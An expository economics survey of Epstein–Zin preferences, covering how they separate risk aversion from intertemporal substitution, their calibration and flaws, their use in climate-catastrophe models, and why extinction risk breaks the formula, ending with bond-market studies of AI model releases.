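# Epstein–Zin preferences in economic models of catastrophic and existential AI risk

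## How Epstein–Zin utility separates risk from time

Epstein–Zin preferences are a formula that economists use to value uncertain consumption over many years. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published it in 1989, and Philippe Weil published much the same formula at about the same time. It sets how much people dislike risk separately from how readily they accept having little in some years and more in others. The standard model ties these two attitudes together. Economists first used the formula in finance. *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein–Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (Tai, 2026) lists uses in the pricing of options, corporate credit and shares, and *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) adds business cycles, taxation and climate change.

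The best-known economic models that weigh faster growth from artificial intelligence against a chance of human extinction use the standard model of preferences rather than Epstein–Zin utility. Whether this matters depends on exactly which preferences the standard model links, and on the drawbacks of separating them.

### One coefficient for two attitudes

The standard model is additive expected utility. Each year's consumption c yields a utility u(c). The model discounts later years by a factor β (beta) per year, adds up the years and averages over the possible outcomes. The usual choice for u is

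u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(c) = log c when η = 1.

This function has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's attitude to gaining or losing a given percentage of her consumption does not depend on how rich she is. The coefficient η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. That value is c^(−η), so at η = 2 someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much from an extra unit.

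That curvature represents both aversion to risk across outcomes and reluctance to let consumption vary from year to year. Economists measure this reluctance inversely by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ (psi), which is the percentage by which people raise next year's consumption relative to this year's when the gross return on saving rises by 1%. A saver who earns a gross return R saves until c₀^(−η) = βR·c₁^(−η), so c₁/c₀ = (βR)^(1/η) and ψ = 1/η.

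A person's aversion to risk need not match their aversion to uneven consumption over time. Someone may refuse every gamble with her pension and yet not have minded living on very little as a student. Standard expected utility links the two attitudes only because it applies the same curved utility function when summing over dates and averaging over outcomes.

Using η for both risk aversion and preferences about consumption over time does most harm where a choice brings both fast growth and a chance of disaster. As an illustration, suppose an economist sets η = 5 because they think people dread disaster, and consumption is certain to grow tenfold in fifty years. An extra unit of consumption is then worth a hundred-thousandth as much to people in fifty years as to people now. An investment that costs one unit today and returns a thousand units in fifty years is therefore not worth making, even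 though the return is certain and there is no discounting for time as such. At η = 1, the same investment is worth a hundred times its cost, but the model then implies only mild risk aversion. A high η also gives less weight to a disaster that strikes the richer future world, a difficulty that climate economists have had to face.

### From the timing of news to a new formula

The solution came from work on a different question. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, built a theory of choice for people who may care when uncertainty resolves. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, give a simple example. Consumption is fixed in periods 0 and 1, and a coin toss in either period 1 or period 2 determines whether it will be permanently high or permanently low from period 2 on. Learning the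 result early doesn't help people plan, because the coin determines consumption itself rather than income. Under additive utility, people are indifferent between the two dates for the toss, but Kreps and Porteus's theory allows them to prefer one to the other.

To do so they valued the future backwards, one period at a time. First one collapses the gamble over next year's value into a single sure number, and then one combines that number with this year's consumption. Once these are separate steps, they need not use the same curve. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, exploited this to disentangle attitudes to risk from substitution over time. The version of their formula that nearly everyone now uses is

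V = [(1−β)·c^(1−1/ψ) + β·CE^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

CE = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

The second line of the formula starts with V′, the value of everything from next year on, which depends on how the coming year turns out. It raises each possible value to the power 1−γ, averages the results by their probabilities (the E), and then undoes the power. This gives CE, the certainty equivalent, which is the sure value a person would accept in place of the gamble. When γ (gamma) is 0, CE is the plain average. As γ rises, bad outcomes count for more and CE falls. γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and it appears nowhere else in the formula.

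The first line blends this year's consumption with the certainty equivalent, giving weight 1−β to the present and β to the future. When ψ is high, the blend is close to a plain weighted average, so high consumption in one year can make up for low consumption in another. A low ψ moves the blend closer to the smaller of the two values. The outer exponent converts the result back to units of consumption, so a path that stays at c forever has the value c. At ψ = 1 or γ = 1, the formula as written is undefined and is replaced by a limit that uses logarithms. *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (Lujan, 2026) derives this limit.

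Additive utility is still in there. Set γ = 1/ψ and call the common value η. The exponents on the certainty equivalent cancel, which leaves

V^(1−η) = (1−β)·c^(1−η) + β·E[V′^(1−η)].

Substituting for V′, then for the value after that, and so on, turns the right-hand side into the discounted expected sum of c^(1−η), which is the sum we started with.

People always prefer a given risk to be resolved early when γ is above 1/ψ, and late when it is below. Our own calculation for the case ψ = 1 shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides how much people will consume from a date n years ahead, and consumption is fixed until then. If the toss happens at that date, people judge it with the full coefficient γ. If it happens n years sooner, the certain years in between reduce the difference in value between heads and tails before the adjustment for risk applies, and the effective coefficient is only 1 +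 β^n·(γ−1). With β = 0.98, γ = 10 and n = 50, the effective coefficient is about 4.3 instead of 10, so people are much less averse to the same gamble when it is resolved early.

### A 1% chance of losing 30%

Consider next a catastrophe, in the sense of a large loss that humanity survives. This example too is worked here and comes from no paper. Next year there is a 1% chance that consumption falls by 30% and never recovers; otherwise it stays at its present level, 1, for good. The expected loss is 0.30%. Each branch is a constant path, so its value is simply 1 or 0.7, and

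CE = (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.7^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

At γ = 2 the certainty-equivalent loss is about 0.43%, meaning people would give up that share of all consumption from next year on to eliminate the risk. The loss rises to 0.78% at γ = 5 and 2.3% at γ = 10, which is nearly eight times the expected loss. It jumps at γ = 10 because the term 0.7^(−9) is about 25, which makes the unlikely branch a fifth of the total.

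These figures don't depend on ψ, because consumption does not vary over time once the uncertainty is resolved. An additive model gives the same 2.3% only if η = 10, which forces ψ to be 0.1. If consumption grew steadily at 2% a year, people with these preferences would need an interest rate about 20 percentage points above their rate of impatience before they would save willingly. Epstein–Zin utility can keep γ at 10 while setting ψ to 1.5, which reduces that gap to 1.3 points.

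If the loss is delayed, the date when people learn whether it will happen matters again. Suppose the 30% loss would begin in fifty years, still with γ = 10, β = 0.98 and ψ = 1. People who will find out only then would give up 2.3% of consumption from that date on to avoid the risk. If they will find out next year instead, they would give up about 0.7% over the same period.

### The values economists use

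Most of what economists believe about γ and ψ in this formula comes from asset prices, above all from the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned over safe bonds. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to the puzzling size of this premium in 1985. They treated ten as the highest reasonable value for risk aversion, and later work has largely kept to that bound. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's 2004 long-run risk model, in which the growth rate drifts slowly up and down, uses γ = 7.5 or 10 with ψ = 1.5. Robert Barro's model of rare disasters uses γ = 4 and ψ = 2, with a 1.7% chance each year of a fall that averages 29%, close to the size of the loss above. Jessica Wachter's model, in which the probability of disaster varies over time, uses γ = 3 and ψ = 1. The pair γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 remains a common benchmark, and Lujan used it in 2026.

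γ exceeds 1/ψ in all of these cases. But the values of γ vary widely, and in the 30% example this variation changes the answer about as much as most people's disagreements about the probability would.

Economists disagree about whether ψ is above or below 1. Asset-pricing researchers favor values above 1. Epstein and colleagues report that a lower value makes the safe interest rate too high or too volatile in Bansal and Yaron's model, and that Wachter's model has the same problem. Barro objects that with ψ below 1, a rise in economic uncertainty would push share prices up relative to dividends, which is not what happens. Estimates from how people save instead suggest a value below 1. Tomáš Havránek and co-authors pooled 169 published studies and found a mean of 0.5, with large differences between countries. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg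 and colleagues, 2020) treats a ψ below 1 as the relevant case in most of the literature. The asset-pricing values make a particular model fit market data, and a model with a different account of how consumption moves might fit with other values, though Epstein and colleagues knew of none that did so with ψ below 1. It seems wise to try values both above and below 1.

### Paying for news that nobody can use

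Epstein and colleagues used a thought experiment to measure the preference for early news. You face the risky consumption of one of these models for the rest of time. What fraction of it, now and forever, would you give up to have all the risk resolved next month, if you could do nothing with the information? They call this fraction the timing premium, and they compare it with the fraction the same person would give up to eliminate the risk altogether.

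| Model of consumption | γ | ψ | Price of early news | Price of removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Yaron, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% | 48% or 56% |
| Bansal and Yaron, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% | 48% or 57% |
| Barro, disasters independent from year to year | 4 | 2 | 18% | 29% |
| Wachter, drifting probability of disaster | 3 | 1 | 42% | 65% |
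| Wachter, with the drift removed | 3 | 1 | 22% | 46% |

Epstein and colleagues find these premiums implausible, which seems right, since few people would probably give up a quarter of their consumption just to learn their future sooner. Much of the premium comes from the persistence of changes in growth. When growth varies independently from month to month, the premium drops to 9.5% at γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, and to 1.2% at γ = 2.

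Kreps and Porteus suggested one defence of the timing premium, that early news might be useful for plans the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues grant that this is plausible in theory but want a concrete example before they believe early news could be worth so much. Relief from anxiety cannot explain the premium. Anxiety should make a gamble harder to accept the longer one has to wait for the result, so people would change their minds as the date drew near, and recursive utility rules out such reversals. The best defence is more modest. Epstein has long regarded the premium as a side effect of separating γ from ψ that should be kept small, and on that view a modeller should report its size along with the two coefficients.

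There is little evidence on whether people have any such preference, and what there is tends to count against the formula. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports an experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer in which roughly 40% of the subjects did not care about timing. The premia that the formula predicted from each subject's other choices also correlated negatively with the measured premia.

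Kubler and colleagues favour a different model. It takes the certainty equivalent, as seen from today, of consumption at each future date, then adds up the discounted certainty equivalents. This separates risk from time completely and places no value on early news, but people may later abandon the plan they made today. If consumption growth is independent from year to year, this inconsistency disappears and the model yields exactly the same asset returns as Epstein–Zin utility. Otherwise, the inconsistency can reduce welfare, by about 4% in an example with calibrated asset prices, γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5.

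Stanca finds that, at the usual parameters, people with Epstein–Zin preferences would also pay an unreasonable share of their wealth to remove persistence from consumption growth. They would rather have a new coin toss set their consumption every period than have a single toss fix it for all time. The single toss gives more information, but repeated tosses let good years offset bad ones. This dislike of persistent risk seems right for permanent catastrophes, which allow no offsetting. Stanca proposes a more flexible function for risk, which produces a similar dislike with a lower and more realistic γ.

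The practical worry for a model of public policy is that part of the spending it recommends on finding out whether a technology is dangerous would reflect a preference for knowing sooner, rather than anything people could do with the knowledge.

### Choosing what is worse in every case

The other objection is that Epstein–Zin preferences can be irrational because they are not always monotone. A person with monotone preferences never picks an option when another would turn out better for her in every possible state of the world. In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) worked out all the preferences that are both recursive and monotone, and several of those that Epstein, Zin and Weil proposed are not among them. The usual Epstein–Zin form is monotone only if ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ.

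Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand (2016), in *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave*, give a numerical example with parameters equivalent to ψ = 2 and γ = 1.5. Each lottery pays a guaranteed amount today and either a low or a high amount next period, with equal probability.

| Lottery | Pays today | Pays next period | Value if the low amount is certain | Value if the high amount is certain | Value before the draw |
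|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 or 7 | 9.00 | 21.58 | 11.91 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 or 9 | 8.97 | 19.49 | 12.15 |

Lottery A is better than lottery B whether the draw is good or bad, yet before the draw the formula ranks B higher. This happens because the formula adjusts next period's amounts for risk on their own, then adds today's consumption. Lottery A's 4 units today would soften a bad draw, but the formula sets the penalty for that draw before counting them.

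One can object that the margins here are small and that the example was built to make the point. The 2016 work supports this objection, since in its model of household saving over a lifetime, violations of monotonicity had little effect and Epstein–Zin utility gave results close to those of a monotone alternative. This is reassuring about pensions, but less so about a choice in which a whole society trades sure consumption now against a very large gamble later, because the order of the steps matters in such a choice.

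The monotone alternative is the risk-sensitive preferences of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent:

U = (1−β)·u(c) − (β/k)·log E[e^(−kU′)].

Here k sets the aversion to risk, and the formula reduces to additive utility as k goes to zero. Moving today's utility inside the expectation changes nothing, so the cushion counts. Within the Kreps–Porteus class, this is the only family that is monotone and still separates risk aversion from ψ. It has its own drawback: except at ψ = 1, how people judge a gamble over 30% of their consumption depends on how rich they are, which is awkward in a model where consumption may grow many times over. At ψ = 1 the two formulas coincide, with γ = 1 + k. If a model gives much the same answer at ψ = 1 as at the modeller's preferred value, the modeller therefore has some assurance that the answer does not rest on a dominated choice.

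## What the preferences change in models of climate catastrophe

Economists have used Epstein–Zin preferences to study disasters in two ways. Some infer the risk of disaster from share prices and interest rates, then estimate what people would pay to remove it. Others build the preferences into a joint model of the climate and the economy and calculate the harm from one more ton of carbon.

### Reading disasters from the stock market

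Pindyck and Wang started from financial data in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (2009 working paper, revised 2012, published 2013) because they wanted to cover events such as nuclear terrorism or a "mega-virus", which have little or no historical record.

In Pindyck and Wang's model, output is a fixed proportion of a single stock of capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as machines. The stock fluctuates slightly all the time, and occasionally a shock permanently destroys part of it. λ is the average number of shocks a year, and Z is the fraction of capital that survives a shock. Large losses are rarer than small ones. The chance that a shock destroys at least a fraction L of the capital is (1−L) raised to a power that Pindyck and Wang infer along with the model's other parameters.

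They do this one step at a time, using US data for 1947 to 2008. The variance of monthly share returns, their lopsidedness and the frequency of extreme months together imply small fluctuations with a volatility σ of 13.55% a year, λ = 0.734 and a power of 23.17. A shock therefore arrives about every sixteen months and destroys 4% of capital on average. Next comes the equity premium, which is 6.6% a year in their data and which the model equates with

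γσ² + λ·E[(1−Z)(Z^(−γ) − 1)].

1−Z is the share lost in a shock, and Z^(−γ) − 1 is the resulting rise in the value of an extra unit of consumption. The only remaining unknown is γ, which is 3.07. The interest rate of 0.8% then relates ψ to the rate at which people discount the future, but does not determine both. Pindyck and Wang therefore chose ψ = 1.5 from the range in the literature, and this implies a discount rate of just under 5% a year.

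The last step is to calculate the highest permanent consumption tax that people would accept to remove the risk. In this model, lifetime value is proportional to capital, so a permanent tax at rate τ hurts a household as much as losing a share τ of its capital. If lifetime value per unit of capital is b with the risk and b* without it, the highest acceptable rate is τ = 1 − b/b*.

| Largest loss that remains possible | Highest tax, ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 | ψ = 2 |
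|---|---|---|---|
| None (no shocks at all) | 47.4% | 52.2% | 56.0% |
| 10% of capital | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| 15% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These rates are upper limits on what protection is worth, not estimates of its cost. Risk aversion accounts for a good part of them. Insurance against losses of 15% or more would cost 1.9 times the average payout, and insurance against losses of 40% or more would cost 5.6 times. ψ hardly matters for large shocks, partly because Pindyck and Wang change the discount rate along with ψ to keep the interest rate at 0.8%.

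There is more reason to doubt the model's probabilities than its preferences. The model gives a 57% chance of at least one loss of 15% or more within fifty years. But the data, which cover 62 years, contain no sudden loss of even 10%. By our calculation, the model implies about four losses of at least 10% over that period, and only a 2% chance of none. Pindyck and Wang reply that rare events may well be missing from a sample and that investors still price them. This defence is stronger for losses of 15% or more, since the model implies a 35% chance of seeing none in 62 years. They also point out that their average loss among shocks above 10%, 13.7%, is very close to what Robert Barro and Tao Jin estimated from the records of many countries. The frequency of these shocks matches less well, at 6.2% a year compared with 3.8% in Barro's work with José Ursúa. Pindyck and Wang did not test the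 model statistically, and they acknowledge that the taxes would be lower if economies recovered after a shock.

### Carbon, growth and tipping points

Climate models must account for losses that arrive decades after the decisions that cause them. The usual measure is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai and Lontzek, 2019) calculates it with DSICE, a model that adds risk to William Nordhaus's DICE model. The working paper behind the article, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), reports the calculations in detail.

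Nine numbers describe the world in any year: the capital stock, the carbon in the air, upper ocean and deep ocean, the temperatures of air and ocean, the level of productivity, its current tendency to grow or shrink, and the condition of a "tipping element" such as the Greenland ice sheet. A planner who knows all nine chooses how much the world consumes and how far it cuts emissions. With S for the nine numbers and a prime for next year, her problem when ψ is above 1 is

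W(S) = max { u + β·(E[W′(S′)^Θ])^(1/Θ) }, where Θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ).

This is the Epstein–Zin recursion again, with value W measured in utility rather than consumption. The year's utility u has curvature 1/ψ, and Θ adds any risk aversion beyond 1/ψ. The computer starts 600 years ahead and works backwards one year at a time. The largest case involved 366 billion small optimisation problems and took almost eight hours on 110,688 processor cores.

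If M is the carbon in the air and K the capital stock, the social cost of carbon is

−(∂W/∂M) / (∂W/∂K),

the value lost through one more ton of carbon divided by the value gained through one more dollar of capital. Because it is a ratio, more risk can push it down. A cautious planner facing an uncertain economy also wants more capital in reserve, and carbon may become cheaper relative to capital even if the damage worries her more.

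Cai and colleagues first left out climate tipping points and made only economic growth uncertain, with good and bad spells that persist. The table shows the social cost of carbon in 2005, in dollars per ton of carbon (the cost per ton of carbon dioxide is 12/44 as much).

| ψ | No risk | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 39 | 49 | 60 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
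| 1.5 | 94 | 86 | 71 | 61 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 111 | 99 | 76 | 62 | 57 |

Greater risk aversion (γ) raises the social cost of carbon when ψ is low and lowers it when ψ is high. Cai and colleagues explain this with the extreme case of infinite γ, in which the planner acts as if productivity were certain to fall forever. Raising γ therefore has much the same effect as expecting slower growth.

A short calculation of our own shows why slower growth can raise or lower the cost of carbon, depending on ψ. Suppose output and consumption grow at a rate g. Damage from warming is a share of output, so it also grows at g, while the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at g/ψ. Future damage therefore gains weight at the rate g(1 − 1/ψ), so growth raises the cost of today's carbon if ψ is above 1 and lowers it if ψ is below 1. At γ = 10 the risk adjustment roughly cancels the growth, and the cost is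 $60 to $62 whatever the value of ψ. The dominated choices that Epstein–Zin utility permits when ψ is not 1 therefore probably do not explain this result.

Next they made growth certain again and added a climate tipping point. In the benchmark, each degree of warming adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of tipping. Once the climate tips, damage builds up in stages over about fifty years and ends at one of three equally likely levels, which average 5% of output. The planner learns which level it will be only when the climate tips.

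This risk doubles the social cost of carbon in 2005, from $94 to $188, although the climate has a 25% chance of tipping before 2150. If the climate tips, the cost falls at once, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it.

With tipping alone, a higher γ raises the cost at every ψ, because cutting emissions makes the disaster less likely and so works as insurance. But avoiding ordinary warming damage is poor insurance against a weak economy, since that damage is largest when the world is rich. The effect of γ under tipping grows with the size of the loss. In runs at ψ = 1.5 with a fast and fairly likely tipping process, increasing γ from 2 to 10 raises the cost from $149 to $155 when the average loss is 2.5% of output, and from $375 to $462 when it is 10%. Lowering ψ to 0.5 has a much larger effect, cutting the $462 to $144. Because β stays fixed in these runs, a lower ψ also means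 a higher interest rate, so damage decades away counts for much less. In Pindyck and Wang's model, ψ hardly affects the taxes because shocks can strike at any moment and the interest rate does not change.

With both risks together the cost is $124, and the effect of γ is again ambiguous. A higher γ raises the cost at ψ = 0.5 but lowers it in most of the reported cases at ψ = 1.5 and in all of them at ψ = 2. A more risk-averse planner therefore does not always spend more on preventing a climate disaster. Of the increase from $37 in Nordhaus's model to $124, $57 comes from changing ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 before any risk is added.

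### A carbon price that starts high

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) uses a much smaller model, a tree like those used to price options. It has decision dates in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Between dates, society receives either good or bad news, with equal probability, about how fragile the climate is, and at each branch it decides how far to cut emissions. By 2300 no uncertainty remains. Without climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, consumption would grow at a steady 1.5% a year, so the model leaves out the growth risk that makes the effect of γ ambiguous in DSICE.

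Here, with Epstein–Zin utility, a higher γ always raises the carbon price. With additive utility, raising η to the levels that financial data suggest instead cuts the early price almost to zero, because the coefficient that represents risk aversion also reduces the weight on a richer future. This is probably the clearest case in climate economics of Epstein–Zin utility reversing a conclusion.

The price also tends to fall over time after a brief rise, whereas the average cost in DSICE climbs for the whole century. The preferences are only part of the reason. Insurance is worth most while nobody knows how bad the damage will be, and Daniel and colleagues also assume that cutting emissions becomes much cheaper. In their model, people would need 23% more consumption in each of the ten years to make up for a ten-year delay in acting. But the starting price depends heavily on assumptions about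 catastrophic warming, and Daniel and colleagues say much more work is needed to justify any single figure.

### Where the models stand

Epstein–Zin utility is now a standard tool for researchers, but the models behind official US estimates of the social cost of carbon, DICE, FUND and PAGE, have not adopted it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes all three as deterministic. By contrast, one version of the research model DSICE has five interacting tipping elements, which raise the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

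Climate models with Epstein–Zin preferences remain hard to compute. A recent shortcut solves problems with hundreds of state variables on a desktop computer, but Cai reports its success on simpler versions of DSICE without Epstein–Zin utility. *The risk-adjusted carbon price* instead derives an approximate rule for the carbon price, with separate aversions to risk and to fluctuations over time. Another approach is to train neural networks to solve the full model. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches this method to graduate students and includes a section on Epstein–Zin preferences in climate models.

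### Should share prices guide public policy?

Cai and colleagues defend using market data by arguing that the equity premium reflects how much society will pay to reduce risk to its consumption, and so should also indicate how much it will pay to reduce the risk of climate damage. Like Nordhaus, they prefer the market's way of discounting to a rate that a planner chooses.

One problem with inferring risk aversion from market prices is that the result depends on the model. Pindyck and Wang get γ = 3.07 and Bansal and Yaron get 10 from much the same equity premium. When a model contains more risk, less risk aversion is needed to explain the same premium, and Pindyck and Wang assume that the whole economy fluctuates as much as share prices, by 13.5% a year, although consumption varies by only 2 to 2.5%.

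We also can't learn much about disasters from the premium. By our calculation from Pindyck and Wang's figures, small fluctuations account for 5.6 of the premium's 6.6 percentage points, and losses of 15% or more for only 0.3. Their γ mainly measures how investors feel about ordinary bad years, and Pindyck and Wang then apply it to catastrophes. They say that share returns reflect the "marginal" investor rather than the average person. γ also leaves out people not yet born, who own no shares.

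A government would need a reason to ignore how much its citizens dislike risk, and market prices are some of the best evidence of that dislike. This seems a fair defence of a market-based γ, provided one tries a range of values. The same argument is much weaker for β and ψ, which determine how much people alive now should give up for others who will probably be richer. Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a β of 0.999 a year, against Nordhaus's 0.985. Well-being a century from now has 90% of the weight of well-being today at Stern's value and 22% at Nordhaus's. When Moritz Drupp and co-authors surveyed experts, the median answer for 1/ψ was 1 and the mean was 1.35, while the usual market-based ψ of 1.5 implies 0.67. Since ψ changes the cost of a distant disaster more than γ does in many of these calculations, Epstein–Zin utility does little to settle the ethical dispute about the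 future.

Robert Pindyck has also been a prominent critic of climate models. Cai and colleagues report that he objected in a 2013 article to estimates of the social cost of carbon because the models behind them ignored most of the risk in the climate, the economy and their interaction. DSICE is a direct answer to that criticism. It also doesn't rely on extreme and unknowable events, because Cai and colleagues bound their shocks and still find a high social cost of carbon from a moderate tipping loss.

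The size of the risk still has to be estimated outside the model. The chance of tipping comes from surveys of expert opinion, and the size of the loss from published estimates that vary widely. In one set of runs, raising the average loss from 2.5% to 10% of output raises the social cost of carbon from $132 to $349. To deal with this uncertainty, Cai and colleagues solve hundreds of cases and report the range. Their results are a good argument for a substantial carbon tax, though not for any particular rate.

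### Someone is always left

In all of these models, people are still alive and consuming after the disaster. After a shock in Pindyck and Wang's model, the household carries on with the fraction of capital that remains. They mention that nuclear terrorism might kill a million people or more, but they mainly have in mind the loss of trade and output. In DSICE, population follows the same path whether or not the climate tips. Daniel and colleagues assume that consumption grows steadily after 2400, whatever has happened to the climate.

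The recursion therefore always has some consumption this year and a positive value to average for the next. Pindyck and Wang's averages are finite only if γ is below 23.17. Otherwise, the very rare shocks that leave almost nothing would outweigh all the others.

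## Why extinction breaks the usual formula

To see what happens when a near-total loss is not so rare, we keep the earlier example's 1% chance of a permanent loss next year and make the loss larger. The table shows our calculations of the share of consumption, from next year on, that people would give up to remove the risk.

| Loss, with a 1% chance | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
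| 90% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 83% |
| 99% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 50% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, extinction, nobody is left to consume anything, so the natural value for V′ is zero. If γ is above 1, the formula raises that zero to a negative power, which makes the average infinite and the certainty equivalent zero. At γ = 1, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, and the certainty equivalent is again zero. This happens at any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction makes the future as worthless as certain extinction would. Such a model is no use for policy, because it assigns no benefit to cutting the risk from 10% to one in a million when the value is zero in both cases.

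Economists who study household saving usually use γ above 1 and avoid the problem by leaving the dead state out of the average. But Bommier and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving death an infinite value. At γ = 2, a 1% chance of death raises the certainty equivalent by 1%, so people in the model would pay to run the risk.

Additive utility has a milder version of this fault. When η is above 1, c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative at every level of consumption, so death again ranks above life if it is assigned a utility of zero. The usual remedy is to add a constant to each year's utility, as Jones does in his model of AI. Many models omit the constant because it doesn't affect saving decisions as long as nobody can change the risk of death.

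### Extinction as a change in the discount factor

If γ is below 1, the formula works with a value of zero. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2012) used this case in *Health and (Other) Asset Holdings* to study how people divide their money between health and investments. The formula measures value in units of consumption, and death brings none, so the model needs no added constant to make any life with some consumption better than death.

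Suppose that humanity has a probability π of dying out each year and that the survivors' value V′ is otherwise certain. Then

CE = [(1−π)·V′^(1−γ) + π·0]^(1/(1−γ)) = (1−π)^(1/(1−γ))·V′.

At γ = 0.5, a 1% risk lowers the certainty equivalent by 2%. At γ = 0.9 it lowers it by nearly 10%, so a coefficient below 1 still allows a strong aversion to extinction. The recursion next raises CE to the power 1−1/ψ. The risk therefore has the same effect as replacing β with

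β·(1−π)^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)).

Hugonnier and colleagues derive the equivalent result in continuous time, where people discount future value at the death rate divided by 1−γ.

This effective discount factor determines how extinction risk affects the real interest rate. The less weight people give to next year, the higher the rate must be before they will save. By our calculation, a risk of 1% a year changes the rate as follows.

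| How the model treats extinction | γ | ψ | Change in the real interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it a value of zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.67 |
| Gives it a value of zero | 0.5 | 2 (additive utility) | +1.0 |
| Gives it a value of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Leaves it out of the average | 10 | 1.5 | −0.04 |
| Leaves it out of the average | 10 | 0.5 | +0.11 |
| Multiplies β by 1−π and applies γ only to survivors | any | any | +1.0 |

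The two-point fall at ψ = 0.5 is hard to defend. Extinction risk lowers the certainty equivalent of the future, and people with a low ψ dislike having one period worth much less than another, so they save more to compensate. But they benefit from the extra saving only if they survive, and in that case they didn't need it.

Bommier and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which a person has a fixed sum of money to spend over two periods and may die before the second. With γ and ψ both at 0.5, she saves about half the money if she is sure to survive, but their formula has her save about 91% if her chance of surviving is only 10%. Saving half would have been better for her whether she lived or died, so saving 91% is another of the dominated choices described earlier.

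The formula does even worse if ψ is below 1 and people know that humanity will die out by some date, however distant. In the last year the future is worth zero, which makes that whole year's value zero as well. The same then holds for each earlier year, back to the present. Bommier and colleagues find this collapse in models of individuals with realistic mortality. Hugonnier and colleagues avoid it by keeping the risk of death small at every age. A constant risk of extinction also avoids the collapse, but only if the risk is small enough. With β = 0.98 and γ and ψ both at 0.5, a risk of just over 1% a year brings the value to zero unless consumption grows.

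### What interest rates reveal about extinction

Some economists hope to learn from bond markets whether investors expect AI to transform the world. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so either belief should push up real interest rates. In their simplest example, with ψ = 1 and an impatience of 1% a year, a rise in growth from 1% to 30% raises the interest rate from 2% to 31%. Extinction risk adds to impatience, so a risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

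Chow and colleagues also state that recursive preferences do not affect the link between extinction risk and real interest rates. As the table above shows, this depends on how death enters the recursion, which they do not specify. Their statement is true if the model multiplies β by 1−π and applies γ only to the outcomes in which people survive. The model then uses 1/ψ as the aversion to extinction risk and γ as the aversion to all other risks. This is consistent, but it gives up the separation of risk from time for extinction risk. If extinction has a value of zero and γ applies to it, the statement holds only in the additive case, and the effect changes direction when ψ is below 1.

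Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such movements in US government bonds. The July 2026 revision follows yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They report that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper has the same basic result, that extinction risk and expected growth move interest rates in the same direction.

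Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about the pace of AI from bad using Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and the fall in yields is concentrated around these. The date moved later around the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases with randomly drawn dates, correcting for the number of bonds tested. The fall around the 17 good-news releases is significant over both periods they examine, but the fall around all 30 is significant only over the shorter period, fifteen trading days on either side.

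This is the opposite of what we would expect if news of faster AI led investors to foresee rapid growth or extinction. Taken literally, the model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or some mix of both. Over all 30 releases, the fall in probability would total 2.93 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or abundance so great that nobody cares about the return on a bond, since either would make bonds worthless.

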